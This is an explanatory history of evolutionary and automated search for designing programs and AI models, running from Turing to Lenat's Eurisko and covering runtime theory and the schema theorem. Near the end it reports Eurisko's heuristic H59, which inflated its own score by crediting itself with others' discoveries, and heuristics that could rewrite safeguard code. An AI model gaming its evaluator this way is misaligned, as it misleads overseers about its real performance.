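# Evolutionary and automated search as a way for machines to design better software and AI models, 1948 to 2026

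## What it means to search for a design

In evolutionary search, a computer produces a design by trial and error. It starts with some candidate designs, alters them, tests the altered versions, keeps the ones that do better and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. The design can be for an electronic circuit, a computer program or the internal structure of an AI model. Researchers have worked on the idea since the mid-twentieth century, and in its newest form an AI system that writes text and code proposes the alterations.

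The method borrows its vocabulary from biology, which makes it sound grander than it is. Written out, an evolutionary algorithm is a short loop:

1. Start with one or more candidates, usually random ones.
2. Make new candidates by altering old ones.
3. Test each new candidate and give it a score.
4. Keep the better candidates and drop the others.
5. Go back to step 2, until a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

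The rule in step 2 is the variation operator. It may be mutation, which makes a small change to one parent, or crossover, which mixes two parents. The program or test in step 3 is the evaluator, and the score it returns is the candidate's fitness. Step 4 is selection. The representation is the notation in which the computer writes down a candidate. Everything the notation can express makes up the search space, and the search cannot find anything outside it. Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, work through a search for a program that reproduces the values of x² + x + 1. Their candidates are formulas built from x, numerical constants and the four operations of arithmetic, so the search space holds every such formula, however long, but none with a square root sign.

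Selection can be strict or lenient. Some versions keep only the best program. In Koza and Poli's version, a better program is more likely to become a parent, but the best one may not be chosen and the worst one may be, which helps keep some variety in the set.

### A string of 100 bits

A simple example is a search over strings of 100 bits, each 0 or 1, where a string's fitness is the number of ones it contains. The best string is all ones, but the search program isn't given that information. It can only submit a string and get its fitness back. Theorists like this toy problem because they can calculate how well a search will do on it. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018), in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, note that the results are identical if fitness instead counts the bits that match any other hidden string.

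The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps a single parent. In *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014) study a version that sets each bit of the first parent to 0 or 1 with equal probability. In each trial, the algorithm copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/100, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

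From a random start, with about 50 wrong bits, this takes about 1,220 trials. The chance that a mutation repairs one particular wrong bit and changes nothing else is 1/100 × (99/100)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 270. With s wrong bits there are s such mutations, so each trial has at least an s/270 chance of bringing an improvement. This lower bound falls from nearly 1 in 5 at the start to 1 in 270 when one wrong bit remains. Adding up the waiting times gives the total, 270 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50). *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses essentially this argument to show that the time for n bits grows no faster than n log n.

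The sum overestimates a little because it ignores improving mutations that flip several bits at once. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr give a more accurate formula, e·n·ln n − 1.89n plus small terms, which gives about 1,070 trials for 100 bits. For 500 bits it predicts about 7,510 trials, and when they ran the algorithm 100 times, the average was 7,569.

Random search, or blind guessing, instead draws a fresh string every time without using earlier scores. Each draw has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being right, so the expected number of draws is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. At a billion draws a second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Random search is the same loop with the mutation rate raised from 1/100 to 1/2. At that rate, as Kelley (2026) points out in *All Constant Mutation Rates for the (1+1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, the copy retains no trace of its parent, so the algorithm can't build on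 anything it has found.

So inheritance seems to be worth a factor of about 10²⁷. But this is only half the story, and changing the score shows why. Give the all-ones string a 1 and every other string a 0, and leave the algorithm alone. This is the needle-in-a-haystack problem, and Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, worked out the exact expected number of trials on it for n bits and any mutation rate p:

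$$E[T] = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \frac{1}{1-(1-2p)^j}$$

With p = 1/2, every denominator equals 1 and the sum is 2ⁿ − 1, which is blind guessing again, apart from the first draw. With p = 1/n, nearly all the weight of the sum is around j = n/2, where (1 − 2/n)ʲ is close to 1/e, or 0.37. The total is then about 2ⁿ/(1 − 0.37), or 2 × 10³⁰ trials for 100 bits, so the evolutionary algorithm is slower than blind guessing. It is slower because about 37% of mutants are exact copies of the parent, which it needlessly tests again. An implementation that skipped these copies would match blind guessing but not beat it, because on this problem "absolutely no fitness signal guides the search" (Doerr, 2020, *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*).

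A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) shows that a "no free lunch" theorem applies in this case, so no method that never tests the same string twice beats any other when averaged over all the needle's possible positions. A bigger needle doesn't help much either. In the version studied in *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024), any string with at most k zeros counts as a success, but with k = 10 that is still only about one string in 65 quadrillion.

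Between these extremes are scores that give limited partial credit. One counts only the unbroken run of ones at the left end of the string, so a correct bit further along earns nothing until every bit before it is correct. Doerr and Kelley analyse a stricter score that counts only complete blocks in that run. With blocks of ten, getting nine bits right in the next block earns the same score as getting none right. Here is how the same algorithm, with the same mutation rate of 1/100, does on all four scores. The block figure is approximate because it comes from a formula for longer strings.

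| What the score rewards | Expected trials for 100 bits |
|---|---|
| Every 1, wherever it stands | about 1,070 |
| The unbroken run of ones from the left | about 8,600 |
| The same run, in complete blocks of ten | roughly 200,000 |
| The all-ones string only | about 2 × 10³⁰ |

Blind guessing needs 1.27 × 10³⁰ draws in every row, but the rows differ in the score gap between a nearly right string and one that is far from right. A search needs a score that rewards partial success, and the partial successes must be close enough together for the variation operator to get from one to the next.

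A misleading score is worse than an uninformative one. Suppose each 1 still earns a point, but the all-zeros string gets the highest score. The algorithm climbs to all ones and stays there until a single mutation flips all 100 bits. Doerr cites this kind of "trap" as a case where the expected time is on the order of nⁿ, or 10²⁰⁰ for 100 bits.

Most scores used in practice give partial credit. Koza and Poli's examples include the size of a program's error, the fuel needed to bring a system to a desired state, and the payoff a game-playing program earns. But usually nobody can tell in advance whether a small change in the design will produce a small change in the score.

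### Relatives of the method

Hill climbing keeps one candidate, tries a small change and accepts it if the score does not fall. The one-parent algorithm above is almost the same, and Hwang and colleagues call it basically a randomised hill climber. On the bit-counting score, a plain hill climber that flips exactly one bit per trial does better. It needs about 450 trials by Carvalho Pinto and Doerr's formula, less than half as many as the one-parent algorithm. The bit-string example therefore shows the value of learning from scores, but gives little evidence for the value of evolution in particular.

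Doerr suggests that flipping several bits at once is mainly useful for escaping a local peak, a candidate that beats all its neighbours but isn't the best overall. Simulated annealing can escape local peaks by sometimes accepting a worse candidate. Crossover, which mixes two parents, can also help, but only slightly on this problem. In Carvalho Pinto and Doerr's runs on 5,000 bits, an algorithm with crossover needed 38,437 trials on average, compared with 41,555 for the one-bit hill climber.

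Random search is the baseline that any other method should beat, and an evolutionary run provides it with almost no extra work. Koza and Poli observe that the first random set of candidates in such a run amounts to a blind search, so one can compare the rest of the run against it.

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the score from past trials and uses it to pick the next trial, choosing one where the predicted result is good or very uncertain. It suits problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or computation and there are few settings to choose. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to reward more likely. Reinforcement learning can use the record of what happened along the way, whereas an evolutionary algorithm normally uses only a total score for each candidate.

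Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each adjustable number in a design to reduce the error, then moves all the numbers a little in those directions. When it applies, it is very efficient, because a single calculation shows how to adjust millions of numbers at once. However, it needs a score that varies smoothly as the design changes, and a bit can only switch between 0 and 1.

### Neural networks and language models

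Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph into a probability that it shows a cat. It consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the total, and passes the output to the units that follow.

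A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are, what operation each performs and which feeds into which. Training sets the weights. The computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and uses gradient descent to adjust every weight slightly so that the error shrinks. Hyperparameters are settings that someone fixes before training, such as the number of layers or the size of the adjustments (the learning rate).

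Researchers then test the trained network on examples that were not used in training, because a good score on familiar examples can be misleading. The reference chapter *Genetic Programming* describes the same problem in evolved programs, where an "overfit" solution matches its training examples very well but does poorly on real data.

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It can write whole passages by predicting one fragment after another. Because the text includes a great deal of program code, the model can also write new programs or modify existing ones.

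Designing a neural network thus involves two searches, one inside the other. Gradient descent finds the weights, but the architecture and most hyperparameters change in whole steps, such as adding a layer, or come in separate kinds. People used to choose these by judgement and experiment. An evolutionary algorithm can search over them too, but it may have to train each candidate architecture before scoring it. If each training run took one GPU-day (one graphics processor running for a day), the 1,070 trials of the bit-string example would take a single processor nearly three years.

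### What someone has to supply

A search needs five things before it can start: a question, a representation, a variation operator, a selection rule and an evaluator. In the bit-string example, the question is which string has the most ones, and the representation is a row of 100 bits. The variation operator flips each bit with probability 1/100, the evaluator counts the ones, and the selection rule keeps the new string if it scores at least as well as the old one. People supplied all five parts, and the machine repeated the cycle of variation, evaluation and selection about a thousand times.

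Koza and Poli say that people do not usually intervene once a run of genetic programming has begun, but that the user must first specify the ingredients for the programs, the fitness measure, the settings of the run and the rule for stopping it. For example, someone who wants a program for a floor-mopping robot must state that the robot can move, turn and swish the mop. The chapter *Genetic Programming* defines Koza's "A/I ratio" as what the automatic method delivers relative to the intelligence that the person applying it puts in. Neither quantity has a unit, so the ratio is more useful for questioning a claim than for measuring anything.

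One way to read the history of the field is to ask which of the five things have passed from people to machines. The variation operator is the clearest case. The University of Virginia's *Module*, a 2026 set of lecture notes on coding agents, describes how this operator went from hand-written rules to language models and then to agents that test and correct their own changes, while people still define what counts as better.

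The five cannot be fully separated, though. Kelley proves that for practically any mutation rate, there is some score for which a rate very close to it is the best possible. A variation operator is good or bad only in relation to an evaluator, and a machine that takes over the operator still depends on whoever wrote the evaluator.

Designing AI models is also research. In a machine learning project, a researcher chooses a question, forms an idea, implements it in code, runs the experiment and interprets the result. For example, the question might be whether a network can learn from fewer examples, and the idea might be to show it the easy examples first. The researcher would then change the training program, train the network with and without the change, and decide whether any difference is real, what caused it and whether it would hold for a larger network.

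An evolutionary loop covers the middle steps of this sequence, since a mutation is a kind of idea and the evaluator runs the experiment. The loop does not choose the question, and it interprets results only by comparing two numbers. If a candidate's score is suspiciously high, the loop keeps the candidate and breeds from it, whereas a researcher would look for a flaw in the test.

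## 1948–1975: the first programs and designs improved by random change

In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report, *Intelligent Machinery*, which was published only after his death. He thought that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search, including what he called "genetical or evolutionary search", which looks for a combination of genes, with survival value as the test. Langdon quotes the passage in *Genetic Programming entries for Alan M Turing*.

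The report also described a scheme for teaching a machine. The machine works from a table of what to do in each situation, and many entries start out blank. When it reaches a blank, it provisionally fills it with a random entry. A "pain" signal from the teacher erases all the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them all permanent. This is random variation and selection with a person as the evaluator. Its weakness is that each signal applies to every entry made since the last signal, whether good or bad.

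Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing suggested that instead of writing a program to simulate an adult's mind, one might write a "child machine" and educate it. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, and he compared trying one after another to evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to the hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages," he wrote, and an experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could probably think of a change that would fix it. The changes would therefore come, at least some of the time, from a person who understood the machine. Turing had already taught one child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too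 unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

### Friedberg's learning machine

At IBM, Richard Friedberg (1958) tried to produce working programs without relying on understanding. *A Learning Machine* described a very simple simulated computer whose program had 64 locations, each holding one instruction. A generator filled the locations at random. A second program, the learner, then set a task, ran the random program and checked the answer. The learner kept a running score for each instruction competing for a location. After a success it raised the scores of the instructions in place, and it came to prefer the instruction most often associated with success in each location. It was therefore running 64 more or less separate searches, one per location.

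The tasks involved single bits. One was to compute the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and put the result in a given place. The machine learned some tasks of this sort, but only after several hundred thousand errors. According to Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have.

This result is remarkable because even on the needle-in-a-haystack problem, the one-parent algorithm does worse than blind guessing by a factor of less than two. The learner may do so badly partly because one-bit answers are easy to get right by luck. A program that always outputs 0 computes nothing, but it is right for three of the four possible inputs to AND, and the learner credits all its instructions each time it is right.

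### Mesas and credit

Marvin Minsky, a mathematician at MIT, had two explanations. One was that a small change usually makes either no difference to the score or a very large one, so the landscape of scores consists mostly of flat regions, which he called mesas. Taking small steps on a mesa gives no sign of which direction is better. He thought that on hard problems, hill climbing would therefore fail to find any significant peak more often than it would get stuck on a minor one, which was its critics' usual worry. Friedberg's machine changed one instruction at a time, and most single changes to a broken program do not make it work any better.

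His other explanation was what he called the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a machine wins a game of chess after making a million internal decisions. It could give each decision a millionth of the credit, but this works only if the decisions contribute more or less independently, and machines built that way are weak problem-solvers. The instructions in a computer program depend heavily on each other. An instruction to store a result is useful if the instruction before it computed the right thing, and otherwise harmful or pointless. Minsky thought credit could go only to a working group of instructions, such as a subroutine, so scoring them one by one was unlikely to work.

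In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) reported several improvements. For comparison, they also ran machines without the scoring mechanism, and they concluded that grading individual instructions can help. According to Minsky, the improved system was still a little worse than chance, even with some useful instructions put in by hand at the start. He thought the improvements had only made the search take bigger steps. Bigger steps make a search more random, and a search that does worse than chance improves as it becomes more random.

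Minsky and Friedberg's group could both be right about their own comparisons, since a machine that uses scores may well beat the same machine without them while both lose to blind guessing. But Minsky was right to insist on the comparison with blind guessing. Both he and Friedberg's group reported that splitting a problem into parts and solving them in order did help, though Minsky pointed out that this part of the work used no reinforcement.

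Howard Campaigne of American University tested the point directly. Campaigne (1959), in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning*, gave his computer only four kinds of instruction (load, store, complement and jump) and, in most trials, 16 lines to fill. The task was to copy a word from one place in memory to another. In one of the experiments there were 2⁹⁶ possible programs, and he estimated from his results that about one in 4,000 would pass the test. He tried three ways of changing a program that had failed:

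| Change after a failure | Typical effort before success |
|---|---|
| Rewrite every instruction at random | about 2,500 errors |
| Rewrite one instruction, taking each in turn | about 6,000 trials |
| Rewrite one instruction, chosen by success scores like Friedberg's | over 100,000 trials |

Blind guessing, in the top row, did best. Small steps did somewhat worse, and crediting single instructions did much worse. Campaigne called the paper a preliminary report, and his success scores were somewhat simpler than Friedberg's, but this order is what Minsky's two explanations would predict. Campaigne likewise concluded that a line of code "is not itself a unit".

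Campaigne also estimated how much longer harder tasks would take. Suppose a random program has a 1 in 300,000 chance of doing a certain job, and a bigger job consists of two such jobs, with no reward for doing only one. The chance of getting both right at once is 1 in 300,000 × 300,000, or 1 in 90 billion. The bigger job would take several hundred thousand times as long, which Campaigne put at perhaps a million hours of computer time. He suggested that it might help to build each trial from two earlier successes, taking lines of code from each "much as genes are taken from chromosomes". He hoped that the time needed for a complex task would then be the sum of the times for its parts rather than their product, but he had not tried the method.

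### Evolution strategies

Minsky wrote that hill climbing might still work with a different "heuristic connection", meaning a different arrangement of which candidates count as neighbours. In the 1960s, three groups independently found arrangements that worked.

At the Technical University of Berlin, the engineering students Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began without a computer. They wanted to improve shapes that they could build and test but whose performance they couldn't calculate. Their first test, in 1964, was a plate in a wind tunnel, with six strips joined by five hinges. Each hinge had 51 settings, so the plate could take 51⁵ shapes, or about 345 million. They started from a zigzag, changed the hinge angles by small random amounts, measured the drag, and kept the new shape if the drag had fallen. After a few hundred trials the plate was almost flat, and they already knew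 that a flat plate had the least drag. Blind guessing would probably have taken much longer, though fewer than 345 million trials, since many of the shapes are nearly flat.

Schwefel later used the method on a problem whose answer he didn't know: how to shape a nozzle that turns hot pressurised water into a fast jet of water and steam. He built the nozzle from a stack of metal rings with conical holes so that he could swap, add and remove sections. Its efficiency rose from about 55% to nearly 80%. The best design had a series of bulging chambers, which an engineer would have been unlikely to draw.

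Physics ensures that moving a hinge by two degrees changes the drag only a little, whereas changing one instruction in a program, as Friedberg did, can change the program's behavior a lot.

Rechenberg calculated how large a random change should be when the score is smooth and bowl-shaped and depends on many adjustable numbers. Tiny steps improve the score almost half the time, but by very little, while large steps nearly always overshoot. For a candidate with n numbers at a distance R from the best point, progress is fastest when the search adds to each number a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.22R/n. Roughly 27% of trials then improve the score, and each trial shortens the distance by an average fraction of about 0.2/n. With 100 numbers, the search halves the distance in about 340 trials, and with 200 numbers it needs only twice as many.

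Nobody running a search knows R, so the formula can't be used directly, but successful trials can be counted. On a second model, in which the score rises along a narrow corridor, Rechenberg found that progress is fastest when about 18% of trials succeed. He chose a figure between the best success rates for the two models, which gave the one-fifth success rule. Under this rule, the search takes larger steps if more than a fifth of recent changes were improvements, and smaller steps if fewer were. The rule takes little computation and works surprisingly well on smooth problems. On one of Minsky's mesas, where improvements stop, it wrongly shrinks the steps and the search gets stuck.

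### Evolved finite-state machines

In San Diego, Lawrence Fogel wanted to create machine intelligence, and he thought intelligence depended on the ability to predict. The candidates in his evolutionary search were finite-state machines. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states and a table that gives, for each combination of state and input symbol, the symbol to output and the state to enter next. Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh described the method, called evolutionary programming, in *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* (1966).

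They showed each machine a sequence of symbols one at a time and scored it on how well its outputs predicted each next symbol. Each parent produced a mutated copy. A mutation could alter an output, redirect a transition, add or delete a state, or change the starting state. The better half of parents and offspring survived, and there was usually no crossover. When the best machine was good enough, they used it to predict the next, unseen symbol, then added the true symbol to the sequence and continued the evolution.

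This representation avoids much of what had gone wrong before. Campaigne's random programs were so likely to loop endlessly that he had to stop them after a set time. A finite-state machine can't loop endlessly, because it reads one symbol, writes one and moves on to the next. Changing one table entry affects only the predictions that depend on that entry, and the score counts all the predictions, so a slightly better machine usually gets a slightly better score.

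The results still depended heavily on how the machines were scored. In one experiment, the machines had to predict a sequence that recorded whether each whole number in turn was prime. The score included a small penalty for having many states, and evolution produced a one-state machine that always predicted "not prime". This scored well because only 168 of the first 1,000 numbers are prime, so the machine would be right 83% of the time. When Fogel and his colleagues changed the score to give more credit for correctly predicting the rarer symbol, the machines began to recognize numbers divisible by 2 and 3.

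### Holland's genetic algorithm

John Holland, at the University of Michigan, wanted a theory of adaptation for both nature and machines. His book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) made crossover central, whereas the other two schools relied mainly on mutation.

Holland's candidates are strings, usually of bits. The computer scores a population of them, then draws parents at random, with each string's chance proportional to its fitness. It cuts two parents at the same random place and joins the left part of one to the right part of the other. Occasionally, a mutation flips a bit. The method is close to what Campaigne had hoped for, and Holland tried to prove that it combines good parts.

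For this he needed a name for a part. A schema is a template such as 1\*\*\*1, in which the asterisks stand for "either bit", so that 11011 and 10001 both match it. A string of l bits matches 2ˡ different schemata, and Holland argued that scoring one string therefore gives a little evidence about a great many templates at once. His schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many copies of a schema the next generation will hold:

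$$E[m(H,t+1)] \ge m(H,t)\cdot\frac{f(H)}{\bar f}\cdot\left[1 - p_c\,\frac{\delta(H)}{l-1} - o(H)\,p_m\right]$$

- H is the schema, and m(H,t) is the number of strings in generation t that match it. E means the expected, or average, value.
- f(H) is the average fitness of the matching strings, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population.
- p_c is the probability that a pair of parents undergoes crossover, and p_m is the probability that mutation flips any given bit.
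- l is the length of the string, so there are l − 1 places to cut it.
- δ(H) is the distance between the first and last fixed positions of the schema, and o(H) is the number of fixed positions.

The fraction f(H)/f̄ is the effect of selection, since strings twice as fit as average get twice as many copies. The bracket reduces the result to allow for possible damage from cuts and mutations. A cut can break up a schema only if it falls between the schema's outermost fixed bits, which has probability δ(H)/(l − 1), and a mutation can damage the schema only if it hits a fixed bit.

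In a population of four strings, 11011, 11001, 01000 and 00100, where fitness is the number of ones, the scores are 4, 3, 1 and 1, and the average is 2.25. The first two strings match the schema 11\*\*\*, and their average is 3.5, so selection alone would raise the expected number of copies from 2 to 2 × 3.5/2.25 = 3.11. The fixed bits are next to each other, so δ is 1. With p_c = 0.6 and p_m = 0.01, the bracket is 1 − 0.6 × 1/4 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.83, and the theorem's lower bound is 3.11 × 0.83 = 2.58 expected copies.

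The same two strings also match 1\*\*\*1, whose fixed bits are at opposite ends. Every cut falls between them, so the bracket drops to 0.38 and the bound is only 1.18. Holland, and later his student David Goldberg, inferred from calculations like these that a genetic algorithm works by finding short, fit schemata and assembling them into longer ones. This idea became known as the building-block hypothesis.

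The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish the hypothesis. One reason is that it counts only losses. In the example, a string matching 1\*\*\*1 often mates with another that matches it, and then the cut does no harm. The full calculation for that population, with parents drawn independently, gives an expected number of copies of about 2.65, so the schema grows, although it had looked likely to dwindle.

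It also covers only one generation. The averages f(H) and f̄ are taken over the strings in the current population and change once selection acts, so applying the formula repeatedly does not show that good schemata multiply exponentially.

More seriously, the theorem holds for any positive score, including one that assigns each string a random number. No method can beat guessing on such a score, yet schemata that happen to be above average still tend to get more copies. So the theorem can't explain why genetic algorithms succeed where they do. Lee Altenberg made this argument in the 1990s and identified a correlation between the fitness of parents and that of their offspring from crossover as the missing element.

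With Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest, Holland designed a problem that should have suited his genetic algorithm. Each candidate was a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight, and earned credit for each complete block. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (1994) reported that the genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 evaluations on average, while a hill climber that flipped one random bit at a time and accepted ties needed about 6,200. The main cause was hitchhiking. When one string completed a block, its descendants took over the population and carried its wrong bits in other blocks with them, which wiped out the variety that crossover needs. The result is for one problem and one set of parameters, so it doesn't show that crossover is useless.

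### No free lunch

By the 1990s each school had its advocates, and the question of which algorithm was best in general seemed a natural one. David Wolpert and William Macready, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), proved that it has no answer if "in general" means over all possible problems. Their main result is

$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

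Here f is a table that gives every candidate a score, and the sum runs over all possible tables. The algorithms a₁ and a₂ each test m different candidates, and $d_m^y$ is the resulting list of scores. The equation means that, averaged over all tables, any list of scores is as likely under one algorithm as under the other. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores, such as the best one found so far, therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

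For example, suppose three candidates, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible tables of scores. If a search tests A and finds that it scores 1, four tables remain. B scores 1 in two of them, and C also scores 1 in two, so A's score gives no reason to prefer B or C. The same is true for any number of candidates and tests. Averaged over all possible tables, a hill climber does no better than an algorithm that always moves towards worse scores.

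This result has limited practical relevance because it averages over all tables, and almost all of them are pure noise. For strings of 100 bits and a score of 0 or 1, a typical table has no shorter description than the full list of its 2¹⁰⁰ entries, which nobody could write down. The evaluators people use are programs of modest length or physical measurements, and these tend to give similar designs similar scores, at least in some parts of the search space.

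In 2001, Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved that all algorithms tie on a set of problems only if the set is closed under shuffling, meaning that rearranging the scores among the candidates in any problem always produces another problem in the set. The bit-matching problems with a hidden string fail this condition. Shuffling the scores could give a string with 99 correct bits a score of 3, which no hidden string would produce. So it is not a paradox that a simple evolutionary algorithm can find any hidden string of 100 bits in about a thousand trials.

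The theorem still implies that a search's success needs explaining, because someone or something must have matched the variation operator to the score. In the wind tunnel, that match came partly from the laws of airflow and partly from two students' decision to use hinges.

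## 1976–2003: programs meant to improve their own rules of search

Rechenberg, Fogel and Holland each fixed in advance how their searches would alter candidates. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wanted a program that would find better ways of making alterations as it ran. His programs used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as that if a concept has few examples, a more general version is worth trying. A heuristic specifies a change, as a variation operator does, but it also indicates when the change is worth trying, which random mutation can't do.

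Lenat's first program of this kind was AM, short for Automated Mathematician, which he submitted as his doctoral thesis in 1976. The journalist George Johnson reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, then let it run without any particular goal.

In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) describes how his program AM got from sets to numbers. AM had a procedure for testing whether two sets were equal. It took an element from the first set, checked that it was also in the second, removed it from both, and repeated. Randomly chosen sets almost never passed, so AM applied a heuristic for loosening the test and deleted the checking step. The new procedure kept removing any one element from each set until one set ran out, so it tested whether the sets were the same size. This led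 to counting and then to arithmetic. Another heuristic, to look at extreme cases, led AM to the numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

After about 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts among the new ones Lenat's program produced fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. It defined numbers that were both odd and even, for example. Lenat thought that heuristics written for sets were a poor guide to numbers. He added some new ones by hand, which helped slightly, and then began work on a program that would find its own heuristics. If better heuristics could help to find still better ones, each improvement might lead to another, which is also the idea behind the argument for an intelligence explosion.

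### Eurisko

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes the new program, which stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots. The frame for an energy gun in a war game, for instance, had one slot listing the gun's categories, another pointing to a frame with its firing range, and a third, called Worth, holding a number from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics were frames too, so the program could apply a heuristic to itself or to another heuristic, exactly as it would to a gun or a set.

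Eurisko ran three nested loops. The outer loop picked a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic had an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. The middle loop took the top task and rechecked its reasons. The inner loop ran the heuristics attached to the task's concept or to any more general concept. A task that failed usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

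In one case, Eurisko started with a heuristic called H12, which had often been useful. Another heuristic was to generalise anything that had often been useful, so Eurisko put generalising H12 on its agenda. H12 had a quick test for whether it might apply, made up of several conditions joined by AND. Eurisko made a copy, H12′, that joined them with OR instead. H12′ passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than H12, so it only wasted time.

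Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote a few new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic, and another was never to generalise the quick test. Most were probably too broad, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The first became permanent, as did a variant of the second.

A heuristic called R26 shows how Eurisko used Worth. R26 looked for concepts in which a normally unimportant slot had unusually interesting contents, and made a new version of the concept with those contents in a more important slot. This took a lot of computing time. When Eurisko applied R26 to itself, it produced R26′, which did the same thing but only when there was plenty of time. R26′ proved more useful, so its Worth rose while that of R26 fell, and Eurisko eventually retired the original. This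 was a limited form of self-improvement, since the only change was a condition on when the heuristic ran.

### Why mutation had worked on mathematics

It took Lenat years to get that far. At first he let AM's heuristics operate on one another, and he writes that "time after time, the results were terrible." Trying to understand why, he realized that AM had owed much of its success to LISP, the language he wrote it in.

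AM defined each concept by a short piece of LISP code that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets checks that the thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small changes like this often produced sensible concepts because LISP has deep roots in mathematics and can express many basic mathematical ideas in a line or two. Lenat concludes that AM was really searching among small LISP programs, a large fraction of which happened to be meaningful. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, such changes no longer tended to produce sensible concepts.

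Heuristics were a much harder case. Each consisted mainly of two blocks of LISP code, one for conditions and one for actions, and many blocks were over a page long. In his other 1983 paper, Lenat observes that most small changes to a program have either no effect or an immense and usually catastrophic one. This is very close to Minsky's explanation of why Friedberg's machine had failed 25 years earlier.

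Lenat remedied this by changing the representation. He noticed, for example, that many heuristics finished by printing something, so he created a slot for final printing and moved those commands into it. He did the same for other kinds of tests and actions until the two big blocks were gone. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. A mutation now replaced one small entry with another of the same kind, and a high percentage of the results were useful again.

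Lenat doesn't give the percentage, and he was the main judge of what was useful, so this is an experienced builder's account rather than a controlled experiment. Still, his account agrees with what Friedberg, Campaigne and Fogel had found about representations. It also means the largest improvement to Eurisko's search came from Lenat. The program added new kinds of slot itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. But after 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it had no powerful new heuristic specific to that field.

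### Letting the program alter itself

The three loops were also frames, because Lenat wanted Eurisko to be able to improve its own control code. He reports that letting it do so "has always resulted in bugs", and he blames the program's poor grasp of programming and learning.

Eurisko did a little better with smaller pieces of its code. LISP has a slow test for whether two things have the same contents and a fast one for whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko found that the fast test could sometimes replace the slow one, and swapped it in in parts of its own code. Most of these changes were bugs, but a few were improvements. Eurisko also discovered a class of LISP objects whose internal data it could overwrite. Overwriting the data wrecked the system it was running on, and Lenat found it hard to prevent this from happening again.

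The most instructive failure was a heuristic called H59. Its Worth rating quickly rose to 999, almost the maximum, and Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't at first see why it was so good. Whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is an early case of evaluator exploitation, in which a candidate scores well through a flaw in the test. The heuristics could have changed the code of any safeguard, so Lenat made a small part of the program impossible for them to modify.

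### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko is best known for a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to about 100 spaceships, and chooses about 50 settings per ship under more than 100 pages of rules. The battles involve little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually wins. This suited Lenat because Eurisko could simulate a battle in 2 to 30 minutes.

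Lenat added 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had run their own computer analysis and thought this type of fleet was the best possible. Eurisko altered the fleet, at first at random, ran battles between the versions, and looked for rules that explained why the winner had won. It then used those rules to guide further changes. This took about 1,300 hours of computing and, according to Johnson, some 10,000 battles.

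Lenat's fleet at the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Nearly every opponent had about 20 big ships. In the first exchange of fire of a typical battle, Eurisko's side lost 15 ships and the enemy lost 5, which left 81 against 15. Three exchanges later, Eurisko's side had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1.

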